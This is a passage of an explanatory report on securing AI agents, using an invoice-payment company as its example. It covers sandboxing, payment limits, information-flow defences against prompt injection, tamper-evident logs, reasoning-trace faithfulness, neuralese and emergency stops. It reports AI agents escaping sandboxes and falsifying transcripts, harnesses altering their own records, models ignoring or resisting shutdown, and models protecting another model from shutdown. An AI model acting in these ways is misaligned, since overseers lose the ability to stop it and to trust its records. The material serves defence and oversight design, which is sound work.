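Containers differ in how much the agent shares with the rest of the company's work. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) set out a range of options, which differ roughly as follows:

| Isolation | What stands between the agent and other work | What they still share | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Limits on one program | The operating system and usually the user's account | Low, with little delay |
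| Session | A separate account and desktop | The operating system | A second account to set up and folders to share |
| Virtual machine | A separate operating system, kept apart with the help of the processor | The physical computer | More memory and slower starts |
| Separate computer, including a rented cloud PC | A different machine | The network and any services both can reach | Another machine to pay for and manage |

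An agent in a process container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer, so it may be able to escape if it finds a flaw in the kernel. An agent in a virtual machine would also have to break through the hypervisor, the software that keeps virtual machines apart. Microsoft said it was developing "micro-VMs", small virtual machines that start faster than full ones, partly because of research showing that models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. Micro-VMs were still experimental in MXC when version 1.0 came out.

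Isolating an agent is of little use if the company then gives it broad access to what lies outside. Holmwood found an example in the session container of the June preview. The agent ran under a separate Windows account, so it could not see the user's files until someone shared a folder with it. But sharing a folder also shared everything inside it, and a request for the top-level folder of a drive would have exposed nearly the whole drive. The developers added an emergency filter that discarded such requests, but noted in the code that alternative spellings of a folder's name could get past it. OpenAI's agents likewise escaped through the service that connected their sandboxes to the outside.

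A process container is a reasonable choice for a coding agent that a developer watches closely, because delays would make the agent tiresome to use. An agent that runs unfamiliar code or handles secrets justifies a virtual machine or a separate computer. The invoice agent does not need to run code, so the company can withhold that ability, which takes less effort than setting up any container. Moving the agent to a separate computer would protect the company's other files but not its payments, because the agent could still make the same payments from there.

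### What the payment limits still allow

The new policy cuts the most the invoice company can lose through the agent's payments in one day from 3 million euros to 100,000. An attacker who controlled the agent completely would need at least 30 days to take 3 million, and the company would have that long to notice. The misread invoice for 200,000 euros now waits for a manager, and the payment service refuses to send 50,000 euros to a fraudster's new account.

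These figures hold only if the payment service counts payments correctly. If the company runs two agents and counts their payments separately, the real limit is 200,000 euros. The service also has to add each payment to the total before sending it, or several payments that arrive at once may all pass the check. If the total resets at midnight, an agent can pay out 100,000 euros just before midnight and another 100,000 just after. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period avoids this.

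Attackers will then target the register, because anyone who can add an account to it, or persuade a clerk to replace a supplier's account number, no longer has to get past the first rule. The agent must therefore be unable to change the register, and an employee should confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number the company already has.

The limits also leave room for theft on an ordinary day. The agent normally pays out about 80,000 euros, so a dishonest supplier in the register could collect another 20,000 a day through inflated invoices without delaying genuine payments. Over 250 working days that comes to 5 million euros, more than the account ever held at one time. A lower limit would reduce the loss but would hold up genuine invoices on busy days. No limit solves the problem, because a rule that checks only the recipient and the amount can't distinguish false payments from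 genuine ones.

### Tracking where the data came from

A more precise rule can depend on where the payment details came from. An amount in an order that an employee placed deserves more trust than one in an email from outside. Computer scientists call the general method information-flow control. The system labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before any important action.

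*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind called CaMeL, built by a team that included researchers at Google DeepMind. CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails, and extracts the details the program needs, but it cannot take actions. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies the security policy before each action.

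In the invoice example, the clerk asks the agent to pay a supplier's latest bill. The first model writes a program that finds the email, gets the amount from it, looks up the supplier's account in the register and requests the payment. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the invoice to send the money elsewhere. The second model reads this instruction, but its output cannot add a step to the program, and the account number comes from the register. The attacker may still trick the second model into returning the wrong amount. But the interpreter records that the amount came from an email, so the policy can require it to match a purchase order or go to a manager.

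In tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. The proof covers the routes that the interpreter and its policies control, and it does not depend on either model recognising an attack. However, the models must process nearly three times as much text, and someone has to write the policies. The design also does not suit some requests. If the clerk says "do whatever this supplier asks", the steps depend on the supplier's email, and the first model cannot plan them without trusting it.

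Microsoft's Fides, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), takes a somewhat different approach. One model plans as it goes, and the system keeps a running label for everything the model has read. Once the model has read untrusted text, Fides blocks it from taking actions that require trusted input. To avoid blocking nearly everything, Fides stores untrusted text under a name and shows the planning model only the name. If the plan depends on something in the text, such as whether an invoice is overdue, a separate model can answer that narrow question in a fixed format that leaves little room for an attacker's instructions. A second kind of rule prevents confidential data from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. In AgentDojo, Fides blocked the planted attacks when it enforced its policies, and it could still complete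 a broad range of tasks.

Both designs are easiest to apply when the agent uses well-defined functions such as "pay" or "read email". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster et al., 2026) extended the idea to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner writes out every branch of the task before the agent sees any untrusted content. The design retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use. It stopped hidden instructions from adding new steps, but an attacker could still change what appeared on the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan, so the agent could again do something that the rules permit but the company does not want.

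These systems defend against prompt injection but offer less protection against a model that is itself compromised. CaMeL relies on the first model to write a program that faithfully carries out the clerk's request. If someone has tampered with that model, it could write a program that pays the wrong supplier, even without a malicious email. The interpreter would still enforce the policy's payment limits and its check against purchase orders. A company that accepts Nadella's starting assumption can use CaMeL or Fides to make its rules more precise, but it should write those rules as if the model might produce the worst plan they allow.

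The most useful rule for the invoice company doesn't need a second model. The payment service can require each payment to match an open purchase order and close the order once it is paid. This would stop the extra 20,000 euros a day going to the dishonest supplier, unless someone had ordered the goods. Bills without a purchase order, such as electricity bills, would go to a manager. But the rule depends on the orders being genuine. If the company lets a second agent place orders, and that agent also reads suppliers' email, a fraudster can try to get a false order into the system and then send a matching invoice. The order would have to keep a label showing that it came from an agent that had read outside email, and the payment service would have to treat it as no more trustworthy than the invoice.

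## Keeping records the model cannot alter

The payment rules can't stop every false invoice, so the company must be able to find the ones that get through. Suppose an auditor asks in March why a supplier received 9,480 euros in January. If only the agent can explain the payment, the auditor has to trust the system under suspicion. Nadella therefore asks for evidence that people can read and a way to reproduce how an outcome came about "without relying on the model to attest to it".

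The record should include every document the invoice agent opens, every payment it requests and every approval it receives. It should also include refused requests, because a series of them just above the 10,000-euro limit may mean that someone is testing the limit.

### What the record holds and who writes it

The January payment might leave this record:

| Item | Example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
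| Identity | Invoice agent, working for clerk 14 | The payment service, from the agent's login |
| Versions | The model, harness and policy in use | The system that installs them |
| Inputs | The supplier's email and purchase order 5512 | The mail and order systems, when the agent opens them |
| Request | Pay supplier 31 9,480 euros | The payment service, exactly as it arrived |
| Decision | Allowed under policy version 7 | The payment service |
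| Result | Transfer sent, with the bank's reference | The payment service and, separately, the bank |
| Time | 14 January, 10:42:07 | Each system, from a clock the agent cannot set |

Several systems write the items, so a shared case number links them. The model writes none of the items. The versions matter because an update to the model, the harness or the policy can change what the agent does. The payment service should store the request and its decision before it sends any money, and hold the payment if it cannot store them. Otherwise a fault in the log would let payments through unrecorded.

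Ordinary software can make the record readable by turning the stored items into a sentence such as "Paid 9,480 euros to supplier 31 for order 5512". If a model wrote that sentence, the auditor would again be relying on a model's account.

There is no settled standard for what to record. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), a proposed internet standard, repeats an earlier proposal's minimum fields, including the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the action requested, the decision and the time. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that a September draft with a similar list required the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. An entry reading "invoice agent, payment, allowed" could satisfy such a list without helping the auditor.

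Approvals need the same detail. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's chat window has logged a confirmation for one email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval for it. Because the confirmation comes only from the agent's side, it doesn't prove that a person approved the email. For a large invoice, the payment service should record the supplier, the amount and the approval it received from the manager's own account.

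Companies are unlikely to get such a record from their agent software alone. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that only the harness could write to, and the other 13 kept no such log. Two AI models made these judgements from the source code and disagreed about only one framework, but no person checked this particular finding.

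A harness can leave things out of its records even when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one action at a time. When a model requested several at once, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had such gaps but looked complete.

### How a chained log reveals a change

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash of the entry before. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta, who used it to put reliable dates on digital documents. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a permission system for agents, the calculation is:

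H(n) = SHA-256( H(n−1), n, contents of entry n )

Here H(n) is the hash of entry n, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Including the entry's number helps to reveal gaps.

SHA-256 is too complicated to work out by hand, so take a toy hash instead. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the payment in euros and keep the last three digits. Starting from 000, three payments give this log:

| Entry | Payment | Previous hash | Hash |
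|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,843 euros to supplier 12 | 000 | 843 |
| 2 | 9,480 euros to supplier 31 | 843 | 381 |
| 3 | 964 euros to supplier 8 | 381 | 631 |

For entry 2, 7 × 843 + 9,480 = 15,381, so the hash is 381. The company then sends the latest hash, 631, to someone outside, such as its auditor.

Suppose an employee who is working with supplier 31 changes the second payment to 2,126 euros. Anyone who recalculates entry 2 gets 7 × 843 + 2,126 = 8,027, whose last three digits, 027, do not match the stored 381. The employee can replace 381 with 027, but then entry 3 gives 7 × 27 + 964 = 1,153, or 153, instead of the stored 631. If the employee also replaces 631 with 153, the whole log is consistent again, and only the auditor's copy of 631 shows that someone has rewritten it.

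The outside copy also protects the end of the log. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two entries still fit together, but the last hash is now 381, which doesn't match the copy. However, the copy covers only what the company had logged when it sent the hash. If it sends one every midnight, someone who controls the log can rewrite the current day's entries without causing a mismatch. It also matters who holds the copy because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, others must still trust the operator if it keeps the log entirely in its own hands.

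With the toy hash, a payment of 2,480 euros would also give 381, so the employee could have entered that amount without breaking the chain. Cryptographers designed SHA-256, a real hash, to make such a substitute infeasible to find.

Some logs include a secret key in the hash calculation, so nobody without the key can produce a valid hash. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested such a log with 500 attempts to change, delete, reorder or forge entries, and the check caught all of them. The simulated attacker didn't have the key, though, so the test mainly confirms that the calculation works. A harness that held the key could rewrite the whole log, which is a good reason to keep the key in a separate log service.

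To prevent changes to the log, the company needs permissions that let other systems add entries but never edit or delete them, and storage that blocks changes for a fixed period. The chain cannot prevent changes, but it helps the company find out when those protections have failed.

### Actions that never reach the log

A hash chain cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for a tamper-evident recorder, lists completeness as a "non-goal" for this reason. Dai and colleagues tested the problem by making a harness falsify its own hash-chained record as it wrote it. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed its check all 28 times, because nobody changed the record after the harness wrote it.

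The researchers caught all 28 by comparing the record with a second one that the harness could not touch. The second record included everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the programs started and files changed on the computer. On later runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, this method caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, so a company whose agents work for days may not do as well.

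Reading the record carefully was a poor substitute for protecting it. The AI reader that best distinguished altered records from clean ones caught 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean records. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a log written only by the party under audit can never be enough to confirm that that party followed the rules. An agent that makes a forbidden payment can leave it out and produce the same log it would have produced had it obeyed every rule. A check based only on that log must give the same result in both cases.

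The invoice company's bank statement already gives it a second record of payments. Each day, ordinary software can match every payment on the statement to an entry in the log and every entry to a payment. If the statement shows 41 payments and the log shows 40, either a payment bypassed the log or the log lost an entry. The company has no second record of the files the agent has read, so it depends on the file server to log access correctly.

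In July 2025 a researcher at the security company Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without leaving the usual record of access in the customer's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, this could happen by accident as well as on purpose, and another researcher had reported it a year earlier. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled a full fix for 17 August, but said it had no plans to tell customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists no specific harm from the flaw.

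The fix applied automatically, but it could not restore the log entries missing from earlier months. Customers could not account for the gap because they did not know about it, a problem that Nadella's principle of incident disclosure would prevent. Datadog Security Labs found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, where some changes to an agent's settings did not produce the log entries described in Microsoft's documentation.

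### Reproducing an outcome

To reproduce an outcome, the company can replay the record. It gives the payment service the stored request, with the policy, supplier register, purchase orders and running total as they stood on 14 January, and checks that the service allows the payment again. The service follows fixed rules, so the result should be the same, whereas the model may answer differently if it is run again.

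The company can use a replay to find out why the payment went through, but not why the model requested it. To investigate the request, it can run the model on the stored inputs 100 times. If the model requests the same payment 97 times, something in the inputs or the model reliably leads to it. If the model requests it only twice, the January request was unusual, and the company may never find out what caused it.

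This test needs the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn. METR's investigators had this problem after the Hugging Face break-in. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

### How far to believe a reasoning trace

A model's reasoning trace may explain a request when a replay cannot. Nadella demands access to the trace but does not treat it as reliable. The model writes the trace itself, so the company should store it separately from the record of what the agent did.

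Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls a trace unfaithful if it omits information that helped to cause the answer. To test for this, researchers usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers look for any acknowledgement of the hint in the trace.

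In 2025 Chen and colleagues showed that reasoning models can fail to acknowledge such hints in their traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) found the same problem in several families of models, though it was much more common in some than in others. The measured rate depends partly on the grading method. Across all the models in *Lie to Me*, one AI grader classified 69.7% of the traces as faithful, meaning that they acknowledged the hint, while a method that combined keyword searches with other models classified 82.6% as faithful.

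Even so, a trace can contain much more than the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covered 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an openly available model:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In both the trace and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the trace | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

A company that stored only the answers would have missed most of the acknowledgements. But the study counted keyword references to the hint, and a model can mention a hint without admitting to following it.

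*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), however, argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint, so these tests may exaggerate the problem. *Thought Branches* considers the possibility that a hint works as a slight bias that builds up over many steps, in which case no single sentence in the trace would be false. All of these tests use planted hints, mostly in exam-style questions, so the invoice company can't use them to estimate how often its own agent's traces would omit something important.

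Traces are still useful for spotting trouble early. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers monitor them alongside other safety methods, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. Henry points to OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring traces was not running during the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, however, and METR found that the agents had falsified some of their transcripts, which suggests that traces are more useful for detecting trouble than for proving that none occurred.

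### The argument over neuralese

Current models leave readable traces because they can do only so much in one pass. A model calculates with long lists of numbers, but to solve a harder problem, it writes an intermediate step in words and uses those words as input for the next pass. Neuralese would let the model send the numbers to its own next step, or to another model, without turning them into words.

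The argument for letting agents communicate in numbers instead of words is efficiency, since numbers can carry more information. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) cites a July 2026 study of experimental agents that communicated without words. They finished tasks four times faster than agents using text and were up to 14.6% more accurate. They also produced at least 70.8% less text, which would make them cheaper to run.

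The argument for forbidding neuralese is that people could no longer look for bad intentions in a model's trace and, as *What is neuralese?* points out, could judge its safety only by its behaviour. Microsoft has taken this side with its own models. In September, Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that a draft code of conduct would bar them from hiding their reasoning, and Scribner reports that the draft prohibits neuralese both for reasoning and for communicating with other AI systems.

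A rule against neuralese, reasoning that a model does not write down, would need a limit on how much is allowed, and that limit is hard to set. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that lets a model do more of its thinking before it writes anything down. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the amount of computation Astra does in one step is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra writes down its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI called unintentional, and that Pachocki expects models' thoughts to become harder to monitor.

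Keeping models to ordinary words does not guarantee that people will understand them either. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, warns that agents working together can give common words new meanings. If the invoice agent and the ordering agent came to use "checked" for orders that nobody had checked, their messages would mislead a reader. The record of actions would still show that no check took place. It would remain readable even if the model reasoned in neuralese, because the payment service accepts only a supplier number and an amount.

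### Volume, privacy and logs nobody reads

If each of the 40 daily invoices produces seven entries, the log grows by 280 entries a day, or 70,000 over 250 working days. Storage is a modest problem. The second record that Dai and colleagues kept needed to be only slightly larger than the records it checked, although their version took up 2.78 times as much space because it saved repeated copies of some files. People's attention is much scarcer than storage, so software should do the routine matching and give people only the exceptions.

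The record also contains personal data, such as names, bank details and whatever else appears in suppliers' emails. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping only the fields needed to settle a question, and limiting who can see them and for how long. That conflicts with Nadella's call to "observe everything", since an investigator may later need a detail the company chose not to keep.

Deleting old entries would break the chain, so aiAuthZ stores sensitive content in encrypted form and includes only a hash of it in the chain. The company can later erase the content and still verify the rest. A hash alone may not hide a short item such as a phone number, because someone could calculate the hash of every possible number and look for a match. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the item before hashing it, then erasing that value along with the content.

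None of this helps unless someone reviews the mismatches. One employee should be responsible for each day's mismatches, and the agent should not be able to close them. That employee also needs clear rules about when to stop the agent. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but let the test continue.

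## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An employee reviewing the day's mismatches may discover that the invoice agent is paying for goods that never arrived. Nadella's emergency brake is meant to stop the agent before it pays for more. He does not say who should be authorised to use the brake or what should happen to half-finished work. Microsoft's launch post for MXC describes no such brake, so a company has to build its own.

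The stop control has to work whatever the model does next, and it has to stop every program working on the task. Afterwards, the company also needs to know which actions took effect.

### Asking the agent to stop

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this can fail. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer. She asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. By her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its earlier text to make room, and it lost the instruction to wait.

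At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again in capital letters, but it kept running commands to clear the inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a screenshot in which she tells the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host".

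Because the instruction was lost, this looks like an error rather than a deliberate refusal. But Yue's messages were only more text for the agent to process, and some harnesses do not pass new text to the model until it finishes its current run of actions.

Models usually stop when a request reaches them. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into 150 recorded tasks and work sessions and gave seven models a way to verify the operator's digital signature on each request. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. The highest rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Some models confirmed the signature but kept working. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it wrote, "I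 need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Without the signature check, Qwen's rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. The researchers also hid false stop requests in files the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had usually obeyed genuine requests, stopped in 26 of 32 trials, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. If the invoice agent obeyed unsigned requests, a supplier could halt it with a line of text in an invoice.

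Other experiments have produced much higher rates of resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) found that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that this is weak evidence of a general tendency. The experiment used a single task, a list of maths problems, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one of the 13 models. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how to shut down.

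These experiments cannot show how often an agent would ignore a stop request at work. But even if it ignored only one request in a hundred, the company would not know in advance which one. The company also should not rely on another model to stop the agent. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which all seven models tested acted to protect another model when completing their task would have shut it down.

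### Where a stop can act

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study by a law professor, points out that people can halt an agent by ordinary means, such as closing an account or cutting a connection, because the model depends on other software to carry out its requests. The main options differ in speed and reach:

| Where the stop acts | How fast it works | What it misses | Does it need the agent's cooperation? |
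|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | When the model next reads new text | Everything, if the model carries on | Yes |
| The agent's process | About a second | Requests already sent, and other copies | No, if the operating system forces it to end |
| Its credentials | From seconds to an hour or more | Work that needs no login, and other passwords the agent has found | No |
| Its network access | Seconds | Changes on its own computer, and jobs already running elsewhere | No |
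| The tool that carries out actions | At the next request | Other tools with the same effect | No |
| The model | At the next request to the model | Requests the model has already made | No |

To end a process, the company must be able to force the program to close, because the program may ignore a request. Revoking credentials can be slow to take effect because many systems issue temporary passes, called tokens, and accept them until they expire without checking whether the company has revoked them. Cutting network access may also cut off the log, so the company should leave the log's connection open.

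Withdrawing the model affects every agent that uses it. The harness may also switch automatically to a backup model, which a company is likely to have if it follows Nadella's principle of model diversity. If the problem is in the agent's task or instructions, the backup model may carry on in the same way. The brake therefore has to disable automatic switching too.

The invoice company can best stop the agent at the payment service, where one setting can block every new payment from the agent, however many copies are running. The company can then revoke the agent's credentials and end its process. If the company ends the process first, other software may restart the agent before anyone has blocked its payments.

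Companies that buy an agent may not get such precise control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of 30 widely used agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop function. Some business platforms could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The index relied on public documents and correspondence, not product tests, so it may have missed some stop functions.

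Perez also used two AI models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm involving AI. About 80% involved no stop of any kind. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but absent, 35 involved agentic systems, and 30 of those lacked the technical means to stop. Only six of the 30 were software agents, and most of the others were vehicles or robots, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that do office work.

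### What keeps running after the stop

Suppose the invoice agent starts five subagents, separate agents that each handle one invoice. Ending the main agent's process may leave all five running. A scheduled job may start the main agent again the next morning, and a forgotten test copy may still have a working login to the payment service.

A list of everything the company runs will help, but it will omit any copy that nobody recorded. Short-lived credentials are a better safeguard. If each credential expires after ten minutes unless the control layer renews it, the company can stop every copy by refusing to renew. Subagents' credentials should expire no later than the main agent's. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design in which an agent can pass on only part of its own authority, so a subagent never has more power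 than the agent that started it.

An agent's messages can also remain after the agent is stopped. Perez says a stop could also have been applied at the message board that OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face break-in. If the invoice company stops one agent, it should also hold that agent's messages to the ordering agent, which may otherwise act on them later.

### Pausing, shutting down and undoing

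A pause keeps the agent's working memory so that the agent can continue later, while a shutdown ends the program and may lose that memory. Neither undoes what the agent has already done. Tallam includes less drastic measures, such as narrowing an agent's permissions. If an alarm might be false, the invoice company could block the agent's payments but let it keep reading invoices.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose the payment service sends a transfer and then marks the purchase order as paid. If someone cuts the power between these steps, the supplier has the money but the order is still open, so the agent may pay the supplier again after a restart. Perez describes a similar problem in chemical plants, where a sudden halt can cause a dangerous release. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a set order.

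The payment service should therefore complete or cancel any payment it has begun, and refuse new ones. The agent should not be responsible for this. Some models in Biyani and colleagues' tests ignored an instruction to stop because they had nearly finished, and a compromised agent could use the same excuse to make another payment.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state that the company can return to after a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and its computing environment together, while keeping information from the failed attempt. But restoring a checkpoint cannot bring back money that has left the bank. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always roll back an agent's context, but can only partly roll back its effects on the outside world.

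Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can cause it to pay twice. According to *ACRFence* (2026), a restored agent may repeat a payment request but generate a new reference number, so the bank accepts the request as a new transaction. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which researchers produced double payments through checkpoint failures. The payment service can prevent this by deriving the reference from the purchase order number. A repeated request then has the same reference, and the service refuses it.

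Whether the company can undo an agent's action depends on the type of action. Reading an invoice changes nothing, and if the agent places a hold on an invoice by mistake, the company can lift it. The company usually cannot exactly reverse a completed transfer, so it needs a compensating transaction, a new action that offsets the first. Database designers have used this method since the 1980s. They pair each step of a long task with a compensating step, and if the task fails, software runs the compensating steps in reverse order.

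Suppose the payment service pays a supplier, closes the order and emails a confirmation. To compensate, the company emails a correction, reopens the order and asks for the money back. The supplier may refuse to return it, and the company can't take back the first email once the supplier has read it. *POLAR* (2026) describes agent systems that prepare compensating steps automatically, including one in which a language model writes them. A company that treats the model as compromised should write the steps itself.

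These methods are still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and ways to undo outside effects such as payments in even fewer.

### Who may pull the brake

The company has to weigh the harm from an unnecessary stop against the harm from a late one. Stopping the invoice agent by mistake delays some payments by a few hours, so anyone in the accounts department should be able to stop it. Restarting it is riskier, so only a manager who has reviewed what happened should do that. Where stopping an agent can be dangerous, the company may need to limit who can do it. Perez gives the example of California's oil refineries, where any employee can recommend a shutdown for safety reasons but the operator in charge has the authority to order it. The EU's AI Act requires a stop function in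 high-risk systems but, as Perez notes, does not specify who may order a stop.

The stop mechanism also has to verify who is using it. In one case that Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner, then got the agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. Stop commands should therefore go through the company's login system rather than a chat with the agent.

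People may fail to use a brake that is within reach. In February 2026 a man was trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes while riders passed without pressing the stop button, and he later died. The transit authority then reminded riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but the company can easily remind its staff where the brake is and promise not to punish honest mistakes.

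### Approvals that people barely read

A company might try to avoid needing to stop an agent mid-task by having a person approve each action in advance, but this works badly when there are many requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

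In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to support replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, the decline during a session is a good reason to ask people for fewer approvals.

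People may pay more attention when a request gives them something substantial to judge. Users of the same coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The invoice company could put the payments that need a manager's approval in a short daily list, with each invoice beside any matching order. Urgent payments would still need separate requests, but there would be few of them.

### How many payments go through first

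Suppose a faulty update makes the invoice agent pay open purchase orders before the goods arrive, at a rate of 30 payments a minute. An alarm takes six minutes to detect the problem, and the person who receives it takes another four to stop the agent. The number of attempted payments is:

30 payments a minute × (6 + 4) minutes = 300 payments

At an average of 2,000 euros each, these payments would total 600,000 euros. The daily limit of 100,000 euros would stop them after 50. The agent would reach that limit in 100 seconds, long before the alarm, so the brake would save no money that day.

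If the payment service allows only one payment every five minutes, at most three can go through in the same ten minutes. Even if each is for the maximum of 10,000 euros, the company can lose no more than 30,000. The rate limit gives people time to use the brake while it can still prevent most of the loss. A similar limit on deletions would have given Yue time to reach her computer.

A limit of one payment every five minutes is practical because the company pays only about 40 invoices a day, which would take three hours and 20 minutes. Like the daily limit, this limit has to cover all the agents together. The alarm should count requests as well as payments, because an agent that made 300 requests in ten minutes would still complete only two or three payments, which would look normal. If the service keeps the excess requests in a queue, someone has to clear it before restarting the agent.

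A holding period can help too. If the service waits 15 minutes before it sends each transfer, a person who responds within 10 minutes can cancel every faulty payment. The delay makes little difference to a supplier who expects payment within 30 days.

Neither measure would catch the fraudster who submits one false invoice a day. A rate limit also helps little when a single action, such as deleting a database, can do most of the harm, so those actions need approval in advance. For a coding agent that changes hundreds of files an hour, the company could limit only irreversible actions, such as publishing code or deleting customer data.

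Nights are harder to cover. If the person on call is asleep and takes 40 minutes to respond, the total delay is 46 minutes, and nine or ten payments can go through. At the maximum amount, ten payments would use up the daily limit. The company could have a second person on call and set the payment service to stop automatically if neither answers within ten minutes. But the simplest solution is to turn off payments at night, since the agent has plenty of time to pay every invoice during the day.

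The company can measure its real response time only by running drills. It can set up a test supplier with a bank account the company owns, have the agent make improper payments to that account, and time how long staff take to stop the agent. Some drills should be unannounced, and some should happen when the usual person is away or the main login system is down. Staff should check the next morning that no scheduled job has restarted the agent. If a drill shows that a stop takes 20 minutes instead of ten, four or five payments could go through. Extending the interval between payments to ten minutes would bring that back down to two or three, and the agent could still pay 40 invoices in less than seven hours.

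## Testing the system and checking one model with another

A stop drill tests only one control. The invoice company also has to find out how often its agent gets a payment wrong and whether the other controls work. It could have a second model check the agent's work for mistakes.

### One model watching another

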